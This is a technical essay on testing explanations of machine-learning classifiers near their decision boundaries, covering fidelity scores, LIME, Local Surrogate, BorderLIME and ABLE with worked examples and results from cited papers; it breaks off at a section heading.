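# Testing explanations of classifiers near the decision boundary

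## What a fidelity score measures and what uniform test points miss

A classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes. A bank's classifier might take an applicant's income, debts and credit history and return "approve" or "refuse"; an image classifier takes a grid of pixels and returns "cat", "dog" or some other label. Many classifiers are neural networks or large collections of decision trees, and nobody can tell from their parameters why a given input lands in a given class. Researchers in explainable AI therefore build explanations of them, such as a short rule, a small decision tree, a weighted sum of a few features, or a ranking of the features by importance.

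An explanation can be easy to read and still be wrong. A common check is to use the explanation as a predictor and measure how often its outputs match the classifier's on the same inputs. This fidelity score depends heavily on which inputs the tester picks. An explanation can score close to 100% even if it misplaces the boundary where the classifier's output changes.

That line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which an arbitrarily small change can alter the predicted class. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) defines it for two classes i and j. An input x lies on the boundary between them if, for every distance ε > 0, there is an input x′ closer than ε to x such that the classifier assigns class i to one of these inputs and class j to the other. The full boundary is the union of these sets over all pairs of classes.

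Most classifiers compute a score for each class and output the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. It is zero on the decision boundary, where two classes tie for the highest score, so testers often take a small margin as a sign that the boundary is near. They use the margin because it is easy to calculate from the scores, while the distance from an input to the boundary of a large network is hard to compute. But the margin is only a proxy for that distance, since multiplying all the scores by ten makes every margin ten times larger without moving the boundary.

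### Agreement with the classifier, right or wrong

Write f(x) for the classifier's output and g(x) for the explanation's prediction of that output. On n test inputs,

fidelity = (1/n) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ)],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they do not. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) gives this formula for a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the classifier and serves as its explanation (there, a decision tree three levels deep). One minus fidelity is the disagreement rate, which is the handier quantity for most of what follows.

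The fidelity formula doesn't use the true labels. Suppose the bank's classifier misclassifies 10% of applicants. An explanation that reproduces all its decisions, including the mistakes, has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 90%. A rule that got every applicant right would have an accuracy of 100% but a fidelity of 90%, so it would be a worse explanation of this classifier. The same distinction matters in research on model extraction, where an outsider copies a model by sending it queries. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) treats accuracy as the easier goal for a copy, because the copy need not match the original's mistakes. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues note in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that a copy can be more accurate than the original and still match it poorly.

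In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) measured how much a surrogate's fidelity to a model can differ from its accuracy on the true data. The models output numbers instead of classes, so the measure of agreement is R², which equals 1 for a perfect match. Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's outputs. The surrogate followed the network closely, with an R² of 0.92. The network scored 0.87 against the true costs, but the surrogate scored only 0.67, lower than the 0.78 of a linear model fitted directly to the data. This low accuracy is a defect if somebody uses the surrogate to learn what drives insurance costs, but not if an auditor uses it to learn what the network does.

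An explanation can also match a classifier's outputs while being wrong about the classifier's reasons. If every high-income applicant in the test set also has low debt, a rule about income and a rule about debt can make identical predictions and so get the same fidelity score on that set. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines open language models as surrogates for closed ones, reports that agreement on predictions does not imply agreement on attributions, which score how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Many authors want "fidelity" to cover the reasons too. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) defines it as reflecting the model's true reasoning. The paper sorts the evaluation metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups, 18 of them aimed directly at fidelity, and concludes that the field has no universally accepted way to quantify fidelity.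 The share of matching outputs measures fidelity only in a narrow sense, but its meaning is clear and anyone who can query the classifier can compute it.

A fidelity score requires the explanation to predict something. A rule, a tree or a linear model with a cut-off does so by construction. A feature attribution only assigns each feature a number, such as 0.6 for income and −0.3 for debt, which ranks the features by influence but gives no class for a new applicant. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a common way to get a prediction from an attribution, in which the tester keeps the features it ranks highest, resets the rest to a baseline value, and runs the classifier on the altered input. This prediction depends on how many features the tester keeps and which baseline they choose, so a poor score may be caused by the added step rather than the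 attribution.

### Splitting the disagreement at the boundary

A fidelity score depends on the distribution of test inputs, even when that distribution isn't stated. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* includes the distribution in its definition of fidelity. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) make it adjustable. Their inputs are lists of yes/no features, and the probability of drawing an input is multiplied by e^(−σ) for each feature on which it differs from the input whose prediction is being explained. At σ = 0, all inputs are equally likely (the uniform distribution). At σ = 1, each differing feature multiplies the probability by about 0.37, so the test inputs concentrate around the one being explained.

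Fidelity on such nearby inputs is called local fidelity. It is the usual measure for LIME, which fits a small linear model around a single prediction, and for variants such as the one in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026). But the inputs near a particular input may all be far from the decision boundary. If the bank would approve an applicant by a wide margin, the output may be the same for every nearby input, and the explanation "approve" would then have perfect local fidelity.

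To see what the boundary contributes to an overall score, divide the inputs in two. The boundary band is the set of inputs within a stated distance, or a stated margin, of the decision boundary. Let p be the probability that a test input falls in the band. Every disagreement happens either inside the band or outside it, so

P(f ≠ g) = P(f ≠ g and x in band) + P(f ≠ g and x outside band).

Each term on the right is the probability of landing in the region times the disagreement rate there:

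overall disagreement = p × (disagreement in the band) + (1 − p) × (disagreement outside it).

This is an exact identity for any test distribution and any width of band. Lee and colleagues make the same division in a proof but state a looser result. If the disagreement rate in the band is at most ε, and the probability of a disagreement outside the band is at most δ, then overall disagreement is at most ε + δ. Their bound suits someone who has already tested the band and wants a guarantee about the whole. It leaves out the factor p, and p is what allows an overall score to look good while the band looks bad. Because neither term can be negative, the identity also gives

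disagreement in the band ≤ overall disagreement / p.

A high overall fidelity score is a weak guarantee of fidelity near the decision boundary when the band around the boundary holds only a small share of the test distribution. If an explanation disagrees with the classifier on 0.5% of the test distribution and the band holds 1% of it, the explanation could be wrong on half the band.

Errors tend to gather near the classifier's decision boundary, at least for explanations that get the broad layout right. With two classes, an explanation has its own boundary, where its prediction changes, and it disagrees with the classifier on the inputs between the two boundaries. When a straight line approximates a gentle curve, those inputs form thin slivers along the curve. A better line makes the slivers thinner and closer to the classifier's boundary, so a good explanation's remaining errors are where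 an evenly spread sample has few points.

In a simple example, x is the only feature and is uniform on the range from 0 to 100. The classifier outputs "yes" when x exceeds 70, and the explanation puts the threshold at 71. The two disagree only for x above 70 and up to 71, which is 1% of the range. The band from 65 to 75 holds 10% of the range, so p = 0.10. The disagreements fill one tenth of this band, and there are none outside it. The identity gives an overall disagreement rate of 0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 0% = 1%. The explanation therefore has a fidelity of 99% over the whole range and 90% in the band.

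The difference matters most when the test is small. If the disagreement rate is d and the tester draws n points independently, the chance that all n agree is (1 − d)ⁿ. With 90 uniform points and a disagreement rate of 1%, that chance is 0.99⁹⁰, so about 40% of testers would see no error and report a fidelity of 100%. With 90 points in the band, where the rate is 10%, it is 0.90⁹⁰, or about 0.008%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, a tester needs 299 uniform points or 29 points in the band.

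The 10% figure depends on the choice of band. A band from 69 to 71 would give 50% for the same explanation. A fixed band can also miss small errors. If the explanation had put the threshold at 70.1, disagreement between 65 and 75 would be 1%, and 90 points in that band would miss it about 40% of the time, as often as 90 uniform points miss the error when the explanation's threshold is 71.

### Uniform samples and samples of real data

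A uniform test set contains inputs drawn evenly over the input range. It can have few points near the decision boundary, because the number that fall in a band around the boundary is proportional to the band's volume, and a narrow band has little volume. The more familiar kind of test set contains real cases, such as last year's applicants. It can also have few points near the boundary, but the number depends on how much of the population falls in the band.

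Suppose x in the example is an exam mark and 70 is the pass mark. If only 2% of candidates score between 65 and 75, spread evenly across that range, then p = 0.02 and overall disagreement drops to 0.2%. A test on 90 real candidates would miss the error about 84% of the time, twice as often as the uniform test. If half of all candidates score in that range, p = 0.50, disagreement rises to 5%, and a test on 90 real candidates would miss the error about 1% of the time. The classifier and the explanation are the same in both cases. Lee and colleagues argue that test sets cover the input space sparsely and that this weakness is most evident near decision boundaries. Their warning is fair for real data in general, but not for a population that bunches around the threshold.

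Tramèr and colleagues scored their copied models on both held-out real data and vectors drawn uniformly from the feature space. They found 10,000 uniform vectors enough for stable estimates. One target was a neural network trained on census records. A copy built from 1,112 queries agreed with it on 98.17% of the real data and 94.32% of the uniform inputs, so the disagreement rate was about three times as high on the uniform set. With twice as many queries, the scores were 98.68% and 97.23%. With ten times the original number, they were 99.96% and 99.99%, so agreement was slightly higher on the uniform set.

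In other experiments, the choice of test points hardly mattered. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, extracted copies of random forests (classifiers made of many decision trees) trained on COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants. Uniform and real-data fidelity never differed by more than two percentage points, and where they differed, the real-data score was lower. The copies were almost perfect, which left little room for a gap, so the result is weak evidence that the two samples are interchangeable. It does show that neither kind of sample is reliably the stricter test.

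Khouna and colleagues also hold that uniform fidelity accurately measures how well a copy fits the target's boundaries across the input space. The identity gives reason to doubt this. They report fidelity to two decimals, and a score of 1.00 is compatible with an overall disagreement of almost 0.5%, which a thin band could hold entirely. (Their own extraction algorithm escapes the objection, since it comes with a proof of perfect fidelity.)

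Errors found in the two kinds of sample also differ in how much they matter. The disagreement rate on real data estimates how often users will encounter an error, provided the population stays the same. A uniform sample draws each feature independently, so it produces off-distribution points, which are unlike the inputs the classifier receives in use. Examples are a 19-year-old applicant with forty years of employment and an image made of random pixels. A bank may not care that an explanation fails on such an applicant, but someone who wants to know how the classifier behaves on inputs nobody has yet submitted may care a good deal.

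Even when all the test points are real data, one overall score can hide large differences between regions. In a second experiment, on California house prices, Eshbaugh found that a linear surrogate matched a network's outputs with an R² of about 0.65 in the middle 80% of the income range and 0.29 in the lowest tenth.

### Errors that a uniform sample does catch

Uniform sampling works well for large errors spread over much of the input range. If an explanation is wrong on 3.3% of the range or more, at least one of 90 uniformly sampled points will reveal an error about 95% of the time, and the tester doesn't need to know where the boundary is. The table compares three explanations of the classifier that outputs "yes" above 70, again using the band from 65 to 75.

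| The explanation predicts "yes" when | Disagreement, whole range | Disagreement, band | Chance that 90 uniform points show no error | Chance that 90 band points show no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is above 71 | 1% | 10% | about 40% | about 0.008% |
| x is above 50 | 20% | 50% | practically zero | practically zero |
| x is above 70 or below 10 | 10% | 0% | about 0.008% | 100% |

A threshold of 50 is so far off that either test quickly exposes it, so locating the boundary would not help. The rule in the last row has the correct threshold but adds a false "yes" at the bottom of the range. Testing only points between 65 and 75 cannot reveal that mistake, while a modest uniform sample almost certainly will. A tester who does not know in advance which kind of error to expect therefore needs points both inside and outside the band, and must weight the two rates by p and 1 − p before reporting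 an overall figure.

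## LIME on the half-moons data: fidelity near one prediction

An applicant the bank refuses usually wants an explanation of that one decision. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), provides one by fitting a small linear model that only has to match the classifier near the applicant. The result of testing such an explanation can depend on how the tester defines "near". A 2018 experiment on two-dimensional data found that LIME's linear models matched the classifier fairly well over wide regions but much worse close to the inputs they explained.

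### How LIME fits a local model

To explain the classifier's output for an input x, LIME goes through four steps:

1. It generates many artificial inputs z, by altering x or by drawing new feature values.
2. It runs the classifier on each z and records f(z), which here is the probability that the classifier gives to the class in question.
3. It gives each z a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance from x and σ is a setting called the kernel width.
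4. It fits a linear model g, usually with only a few features, that minimises Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))².

The coefficients of g are the explanation. A point at distance σ from x has weight 0.37 and one at 2σ has weight 0.02, so a smaller σ makes the fit more local. With two classes, the explanation's boundary is the line where g(z) = 0.5.

LIME creates artificial inputs differently for each type of data. It deletes words from a text and greys out patches of an image. For tables, as Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues describe in *bLIMEy* (2019), it first sorts each numerical feature into bins. The linear model then estimates the effect of being in the applicant's income bin rather than any other. If users switch the binning off, LIME fits a linear model to the original features.

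Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating local fidelity on the same weighted sample that LIME used for the fit. This requires no new predictions from the classifier, but if the sample misses a nearby part of the decision boundary, neither the fit nor the fidelity estimate will reflect it.

### Lines that follow the global shape

The half-moons data set consists of two interlocking crescents of points in a plane, one for each class, so the boundary between the classes is curved. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) split 1,000 such points into a training set and a test set, and trained a random forest that reached an AUC of 0.93 on the test set. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one class gets a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect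 ranking.

They then ran LIME, without binning, on three inputs in different parts of the plane and drew the line g(z) = 0.5 for each. The three lines had similar, rather flat slopes, much like a single line separating the two crescents as a whole. Near the three inputs, however, the forest's boundary ran in different directions and was often far steeper. For one input, LIME's line sloped upwards while the nearest stretch of boundary sloped downwards.

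Laugel and colleagues blame LIME's sampling. They say LIME draws its artificial inputs from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the whole data set, wherever x is, so only the weights make the fit local. (Sokol and colleagues say the sample is centred on x but takes its spread from the whole data set, which would still put many points far away.) Each distant point has a small weight, but there are many of them, and together they can pull the line towards the overall trend, so that a feature that matters everywhere hides one that matters only near x.

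To measure the effect, Laugel and colleagues defined

LocalFid(x, g) = Acc over z in V(x) of (f(z), g(z)),

where V(x) is a ball centred on x, the test points z are uniform within it, and Acc is any measure of accuracy. If Acc is the share of matching outputs, LocalFid is ordinary fidelity restricted to a ball. They express the ball's radius as a fraction of the distance from x to the farthest point in the data set, so a radius of 0.05 means 5% of that distance.

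The tester draws V(x) after LIME has finished, so changing the radius changes the test but not the explanation. For all three inputs, the same explanation had significantly lower local fidelity at small radii than at large ones. A map of scores over the whole test set, with a radius of 0.3, showed that low fidelity was concentrated where the forest's boundary departs from the overall trend.

Laugel and colleagues used AUC for Acc, which is slightly different from measuring the share of matching outputs. Suppose the classifier outputs "yes" when x is above 70, and a linear surrogate's score rises with x but crosses 0.5 at 50. The surrogate ranks every "yes" above every "no", so its AUC is 1, although it gives the wrong class for everything between 50 and 70. If the tester computes AUC from the surrogate's numerical score, LocalFid can detect a line with the wrong direction, which was the problem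 on the half-moons, but it can't detect that a line with the right direction is in the wrong place.

### Local Surrogate: sampling at the boundary

Laugel and colleagues propose a remedy called Local Surrogate, which first finds the nearest part of the decision boundary and then fits the linear model there. To find it, they use the generation step of Growing Spheres, a search algorithm from *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2017).

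Growing Spheres begins by drawing n random points in a small ball around x. If any of them belongs to the other class, the boundary passes through the ball and may come even closer to x, so the algorithm halves the radius and draws again. Once all n points share the class of x, it moves outwards through thin spherical shells, drawing n new points in each, until it finds a point of the other class. It returns the closest such point. For news articles with 58 features, the 2017 paper used an initial radius of 0.001 and 10,000 points per draw. The search needs only the classifier's outputs, not its parameters or training data. Because the points are random, it can miss a small region of the other class close to x.

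Local Surrogate then draws points uniformly in a ball around the point that Growing Spheres returned, runs the classifier on them, and fits a linear model to the results. That point lies just across the boundary from x, so the sample will normally contain both classes, whereas a sample around x itself might not.

Laugel and colleagues compared this method with default LIME and with LIME-K, their version of LIME with a narrower kernel whose width they tuned for each data set. They trained a random forest of 200 trees on the half-moons and on each of four public data sets, which cover breast cancer, credit-card default, tennis matches and the popularity of online news. The table gives average local fidelity over the test set, measured as AUC.

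| Data set | LIME | LIME-K | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The paper gives two different test radii for the half-moons data, the first row of its table. The radius is 0.05 in the table's caption but 0.2 in the discussion of the result. The caption and the discussion both give 0.05 for the other four data sets.

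Local Surrogate has the highest average in every row, and its scores vary least from input to input (on tennis their standard deviation is 0.02, against 0.12 for LIME). The half-moons pictures show the problem clearly, but the half-moons scores are the weakest evidence for Local Surrogate, because narrowing LIME's kernel already raises the score from 0.89 to 0.96 and moving the sample to the boundary adds only 0.01. The four public data sets give stronger evidence. The narrower kernel hardly helps there, and on tennis it does slightly worse than the default despite the tuning. Local Surrogate beats the narrower kernel on those four by 0.09 to 0.15.

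Sokol and colleagues object that the comparison was unfair to LIME because Laugel and colleagues had switched off binning, one of the ways LIME makes its explanations of tabular data local. This is a good reason not to treat the table as a test of LIME as most people run it. The objection doesn't affect the finding about radius, because the three lines were wrong near their inputs whether or not the method that produced them counts as LIME.

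Part of the error may also come from using a line. On the same kind of data, Sokol and colleagues fitted a line and a small decision tree around one input where a random forest's boundary was complicated. The line cut off a corner of one class, while the tree followed the boundary closely.

Poyiadzi, Renard, Laugel and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, raise two further problems with Local Surrogate. There is no clear way to choose the size of the ball, and one boundary point may not be enough if the boundary passes x on several sides. For example, an applicant might be close to refusal on both income and debt, but a sample around the nearest crossing would describe only one of them.

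### Neighbourhoods that contain only one class

Local Surrogate fits its model at the boundary, but LocalFid still measures its fidelity in a ball centred on x. If the classifier assigns every point in that ball to the same class, a model that always predicts that class has perfect fidelity. This can happen, for example, when x is an applicant whom the bank would approve by a wide margin.

The classifier in the earlier example outputs "yes" above 70. An explanation of its output at 80 can be tested on a ball of radius 5 around that input, which runs from 75 to 85. The output there is always "yes", so an explanation with its threshold at 71, one with its threshold at 50, and the constant "yes" all have 100% fidelity. A ball of radius 20 runs from 60 to 100 and gives 97.5% for the first explanation and 75% for the other two. A ball of radius 5 centred on the boundary gives 90% for the first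 and 50% for the other two. Of these three tests, only the small ball around the input fails to separate the nearly correct explanation from the other two.

Shrinking the radius raises fidelity in this example but lowered it on the half-moons. The direction of the change depends on whether the ball still reaches the boundary as it shrinks. In *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021), Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues make the related point that a simple surrogate can achieve high fidelity more easily over a smaller region. A high local score can therefore result from an easy region as well as from a good explanation.

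AUC compares members of one class with members of the other, so it is undefined in a ball with only one class and does not give a constant prediction a perfect score. Laugel and colleagues recognise that a test radius can be too small to reach the boundary, and leave the problem to later work. At a radius of 0.05, this problem could affect many inputs, and the averages in the table would then depend on how the calculation handled those inputs.

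A simple safeguard is to report how many test points fall in each class. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) does this for a surrogate fitted around a nearby stretch of boundary, and finds a balance close to 50% for all the methods it compares. Its comparison of fidelity scores is less careful, because it reports its own method's accuracy on that method's sample and LIME's R² on LIME's sample, so both the test points and the measure differ.

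Many authors instead evaluate local surrogates with R², which compares the surrogate's squared errors with those of the best constant prediction. That constant scores 0 by definition, so an empty explanation cannot get a high R². But authors usually compute R² on the classifier's probabilities rather than its classes. If the probability of "yes" rises from 0.95 to 0.99 across the neighbourhood, a surrogate can track the rise almost perfectly without showing where "yes" turns into "no".

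### What happens when the fit is too local

LIME's lines were not local enough, but shrinking σ to fix this can reduce them to the constant prediction described above. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest trained on a wine data set, using several kernel widths. At σ = 0.1, LIME gave every feature a coefficient of zero.

The weights cause this. LIME draws its points without regard to σ and weights them afterwards. With σ = 0.1, a point at distance 1 from x has a weight of e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. Nearly all the weight is then on x itself, and a single point can't determine the slope of a linear model.

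S-LIME draws its points from a distribution of width σ and weights them equally, so the points lie closer to x as the neighbourhood shrinks. As σ approaches zero, the coefficients approach the gradient of the classifier's score at x, if that gradient exists. This works well for smooth classifiers. For a logistic regression trained on the COMPAS data, the best average R² was 1.00 for S-LIME and 0.42 for LIME. For a random forest on the same data, both scored 0.30. A random forest's score is constant within small regions and jumps between them, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and S-LIME also returns only zeros when σ is small enough.

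A very narrow neighbourhood around x would therefore produce an empty explanation for the random forests in the 2018 experiment, even with S-LIME's better sampling. With a smooth classifier, the coefficients are meaningful, but they describe how the score changes at x, which may be far from the boundary. Gaudel and colleagues also found that no single width suited every input. For a deep network that classified time series, the best σ values for three inputs were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02.

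### BorderLIME and the ExpProof tests

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) revived the idea of fitting at the boundary in *ExpProof*. A bank may want to keep its classifier secret, and a refused applicant may suspect that the bank has doctored the explanation. *ExpProof* lets the bank prove cryptographically that it ran a stated version of LIME on the classifier it had committed to, without revealing the classifier. Growing Spheres calls the classifier so often that proving every call would be slow, so Yadav and colleagues replaced it with a search that is faster to prove and called the result BorderLIME.

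BorderLIME picks a few random directions from x and moves along each in equal steps until the class changes. It keeps the closest point it finds and runs LIME there instead of at x. The step length should be small enough that no input from the data changes class within one step. In their experiments, Yadav and colleagues approximated this length by trial and error and used at most five directions and 250 steps.

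Five directions are very few. If the boundary is flat and there are two features, one random direction in three reaches it within twice the shortest distance. With 20 features, as in one of their data sets, only about one in a hundred does, so five directions have roughly a 5% chance of including one. BorderLIME will therefore usually find a point just across a part of the boundary that is much farther from x than the nearest part.

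They tested the method on three data sets (Adult, Credit and German Credit, with 14, 23 and 20 features), using small neural networks and random forests. For each of 50 inputs, they drew 1,000 test points around the input and counted how often the explanation and the classifier agreed. With 300 samples to fit each linear model, BorderLIME was at least as faithful as standard LIME and sometimes more so. With 5,000 samples, it was consistently more faithful for the neural networks and equally or more faithful for the random forests. For the neural networks, the search increased the time needed to generate a proof from about 1.2 minutes to 4.9.

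Yadav and colleagues also varied the shape of the test sample. They drew the test points either from a Gaussian distribution around the input with a standard deviation of 0.2, or uniformly from a cube that extended 0.2 from the input in each feature. The scores barely changed between the two.

The experiment supports the conclusion that the shape of the sample doesn't matter, but only for these neighbourhoods. A model fitted at the boundary can predict the classifier around the input at least as well as one fitted around the input. BorderLIME moved the points used for fitting but kept the test points around the original input, so the results don't show how either method's score would change if the test points moved to the boundary. The evidence that the location of the test points can matter comes from the half-moons, where the same lines scored worse as the test ball shrank, and from the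 arithmetic of one-class balls.

The geometry suggests why the sample's shape made so little difference. Suppose a flat boundary lies 0.6 from the input, which is three standard deviations of the Gaussian sample. On average, between one and two of the 1,000 Gaussian test points would cross it, and practically none of the uniform ones. With almost every point in one class, both samples would give almost the same score, however badly the explanation placed the boundary. If the tester centred either sample on the boundary, about half of the points would fall on each side, and a constant prediction would score about 50% instead of almost 100%. We can't tell from the reported scores alone whether the samples lay mostly in one class, or whether both straddled the boundary and the explanations are robust to the change in shape.

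Yadav and colleagues warn that a neighbourhood far from the boundary contains only one class and yields vacuous explanations. The same reasoning applies to the neighbourhood used for testing. Sokol and colleagues had already listed two separate objectives, approximating the closest decision boundary and mimicking the classifier locally, and said that each needs its own measure. Scoring every BorderLIME explanation twice, once around the input and once around the nearest boundary point, would measure both.

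### Where recent local surrogates put their test points

Most local surrogates from 2025 and 2026 are still tested near the input. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* computes R² on perturbed copies of the input. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which applies LIME to energy systems, computes R² on the perturbed neighbourhood of each test case and averages the results. *ABLE* (2025) builds its local models from adversarial pairs, but it too defines fidelity in the immediate vicinity of the input.

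Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, compare LIME with a method that fits short formulas instead of lines. They test on fresh points from the neighbourhood, so a surrogate can't score well just by memorising the points it was fitted to. For classifiers, though, they report the difference between the classifier's and the surrogate's class probabilities at the explained input, and a score at a single point cannot reveal a misplaced boundary.

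Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) used the largest test samples in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, drawing 50,000 points around each input. They varied σ, using the same value for the fitting and test samples. They measured fidelity by the root mean squared error between the classifier's probabilities and the surrogate's, so lower is better. For a random forest on wine data, LIME's error was 0.041 at σ = 0.1 and 0.545 at σ = 4. Errors were smallest in the narrowest neighbourhoods for most of the data sets and classifiers.

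On the half-moons, LIME had looked worse close to the input, but the two results are compatible because the experiments changed different things. Laugel and colleagues kept the explanation fixed and shrank only the test ball, whereas Shrestha and colleagues fitted a new explanation for each width and tested it at that width. Part of the improvement at small σ may also reflect how little there was to predict, since any surrogate that predicts roughly the right constant has a small root mean squared error where the classifier's probability hardly varies.

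## Finding boundary points with line searches and adversarial pairs

Before testing an explanation at the decision boundary, a tester has to find the boundary. Growing Spheres does this by drawing random points in ever wider shells around an input, but the number of points needed to fill a shell densely grows exponentially with the number of features. Moving from the input in a chosen direction is quicker. The tester can move towards a real example of another class, or get the direction from an adversarial attack, an algorithm that searches for a very small change to an input that alters the classifier's output. Both methods produce a boundary pair, two points on opposite sides of the boundary, and binary search can bring them as close together as the tester likes.

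### Halving the gap

The classifier that outputs "yes" above 70 gives "no" at 40 and "yes" at 90, so its output must change somewhere in between. Binary search queries the midpoint and keeps the half whose ends still have different classes.

| Halvings | Midpoint | Output | Remaining pair | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 40 and 90 | 50 |
| 1 | 65 | no | 65 and 90 | 25 |
| 2 | 77.5 | yes | 65 and 77.5 | 12.5 |
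| 3 | 71.25 | yes | 65 and 71.25 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 68.125 | no | 68.125 and 71.25 | 3.125 |
| 5 | 69.688 | no | 69.688 and 71.25 | 1.563 |
| 6 | 70.469 | yes | 69.688 and 70.469 | 0.781 |

Each query halves the gap between the two inputs, so after k queries a gap of length L has shrunk to L/2ᵏ. Thirteen queries bring a gap of 50 below 0.01. The number of features doesn't affect this count, because the search runs along the straight line between the inputs. The search always finds a crossing on that line, but the crossing may not be the boundary point nearest to either input. If the line crosses the boundary three times, the search finds only one of the crossings.

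A very tight pair is not always the best test. An explanation with its threshold at 71 classifies both points correctly after five halvings but only one after six, the same score as an explanation with its threshold at 50. On a tight pair, any explanation whose boundary falls outside the gap between the points scores 50%, whether it misses by 1 or by 20. To measure the size of the error, the tester can run a second binary search on the same line using the explanation's outputs and report the distance between the two crossings.

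### ABLE: one attack across the boundary and another back

*ABLE*, by Khadka, Lei and colleagues, replaces LIME's random sample with boundary pairs. The name is short for Adversarially Bracketed Local Explanation. The method has four steps:

1. It adds random noise to the input to make n neighbours, none farther away than a radius r.
2. From each neighbour, it runs an attack that changes the class. Call the resulting point A.
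3. From A, it runs a second attack that restores the original class and gives a point A′. With more than two classes, this attack aims at the original class so that it doesn't land in a third.
4. It fits a logistic regression to all the pairs A and A′. The coefficients are the explanation.

The second attack is needed because the neighbour may be far from the boundary. A′ is close to A, so the class changes somewhere on the short line segment between them.

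Khadka and colleagues tried four attacks. FGSM takes a single step along the network's gradient, PGD takes many small ones, and a variant of DeepFool estimates the shortest route to the boundary. HopSkipJump uses only the classifier's outputs, without gradients. FGSM and PGD limit the size of the change. ABLE raises this limit by 0.1 at a time until the class flips, so A can land noticeably beyond the boundary. ABLE does not move the points in each pair closer together afterwards.

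The experiments used six public data sets (credit default, adult income, breast cancer, mushrooms, car evaluation and forest cover type). On each, Khadka and colleagues trained a plain network with two hidden layers and two more elaborate networks, TabNet and TabTransformer, for a total of 18 classifiers. They explained 100 inputs per data set, using 150 neighbours within a radius of 0.2, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. The baselines were LIME and three variants. GLIME builds LIME's weights into the sampling, USLIME gives priority to points where the classifier's predictions are uncertain, and CALIME preserves causal relations between features.

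They measured fidelity as the R² between the classifier's probabilities and the local model's. For stability, they moved the input slightly, explained it again, and compared the two lists of the five most important features. The stability score is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

| Method | Mean R² | Mean stability | Seconds per explanation, plain network |
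|---|---|---|---|
| ABLE with PGD | 0.906 | 0.915 | 1.37 |
| ABLE with DeepFool variant | 0.898 | 0.928 | 0.42 |
| ABLE with FGSM | 0.880 | 0.932 | 0.12 |
| ABLE with HopSkipJump | 0.831 | 0.901 | 2.12 |
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 | 0.11 |
| GLIME | 0.502 | 0.903 | 0.15 |
| USLIME | 0.516 | 0.880 | 0.16 |
| CALIME | 0.612 | 0.435 | 52.35 |

At least one version of ABLE had a higher R² than every baseline for 16 of the 18 classifiers. That count is based on the best of four attacks for each classifier, but a user has to choose an attack before seeing the results. ABLE beat all the baselines for 15 classifiers when using only PGD, and for 12 when using only HopSkipJump. The largest gap was on the plain network for forest cover, where PGD scored 0.972 and LIME 0.026. On TabNet for adult income, LIME scored higher, 0.946 to 0.874.

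The stability results are much closer, and GLIME's average is slightly above that of ABLE with HopSkipJump. Some scores are high by construction. The car data have only six features, so any two lists of five features share at least four, and the score cannot fall below 0.67.

### Where ABLE's test points lie

ABLE fits its model at the boundary, but Khadka and colleagues test it around the input. Their test points are noisy neighbours like those in step 1, set aside before the fitting. To generate one, they draw a vector of standard normal noise and shrink it to length r if it is longer. With r = 0.2 and six features, only about one draw in a million is shorter than r, and the proportion falls further with more features. Practically all the test points therefore lie exactly 0.2 from the input, in units where each feature has a standard deviation of 1. If the boundary is more than 0.2 away,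 no test point reaches it.

This is in some tension with the argument for the method. The opening figure of *ABLE* shows a local model that classifies every neighbour of a distant input correctly but doesn't line up with the nearest boundary. A local model can also track the classifier's probabilities around such an input closely enough to get a high R² and still misplace the boundary.

The baselines were also scored on different points, because each method's test set came from its own sampling procedure. LIME samples a much wider region than a ball of radius 0.2, so comparing 0.906 with 0.502 doesn't separate the quality of the explanation from the difficulty of the region. With 150 neighbours, increasing ABLE's r from 0.2 to 1.0 lowers its average R² only from 0.908 to 0.890, which makes it less likely that the small radius accounts for the whole gap. But even a radius of 1.0 is small compared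 with LIME's region. With 22 features and a standard deviation of 1 in each, a typical LIME sample lies more than four units from the centre.

Khadka and colleagues could have tested the local model directly at the boundary with little extra work. They could have run the two attacks from the neighbours they had set aside and counted how often the local model classified A and A′ correctly.

### Line searches towards real examples

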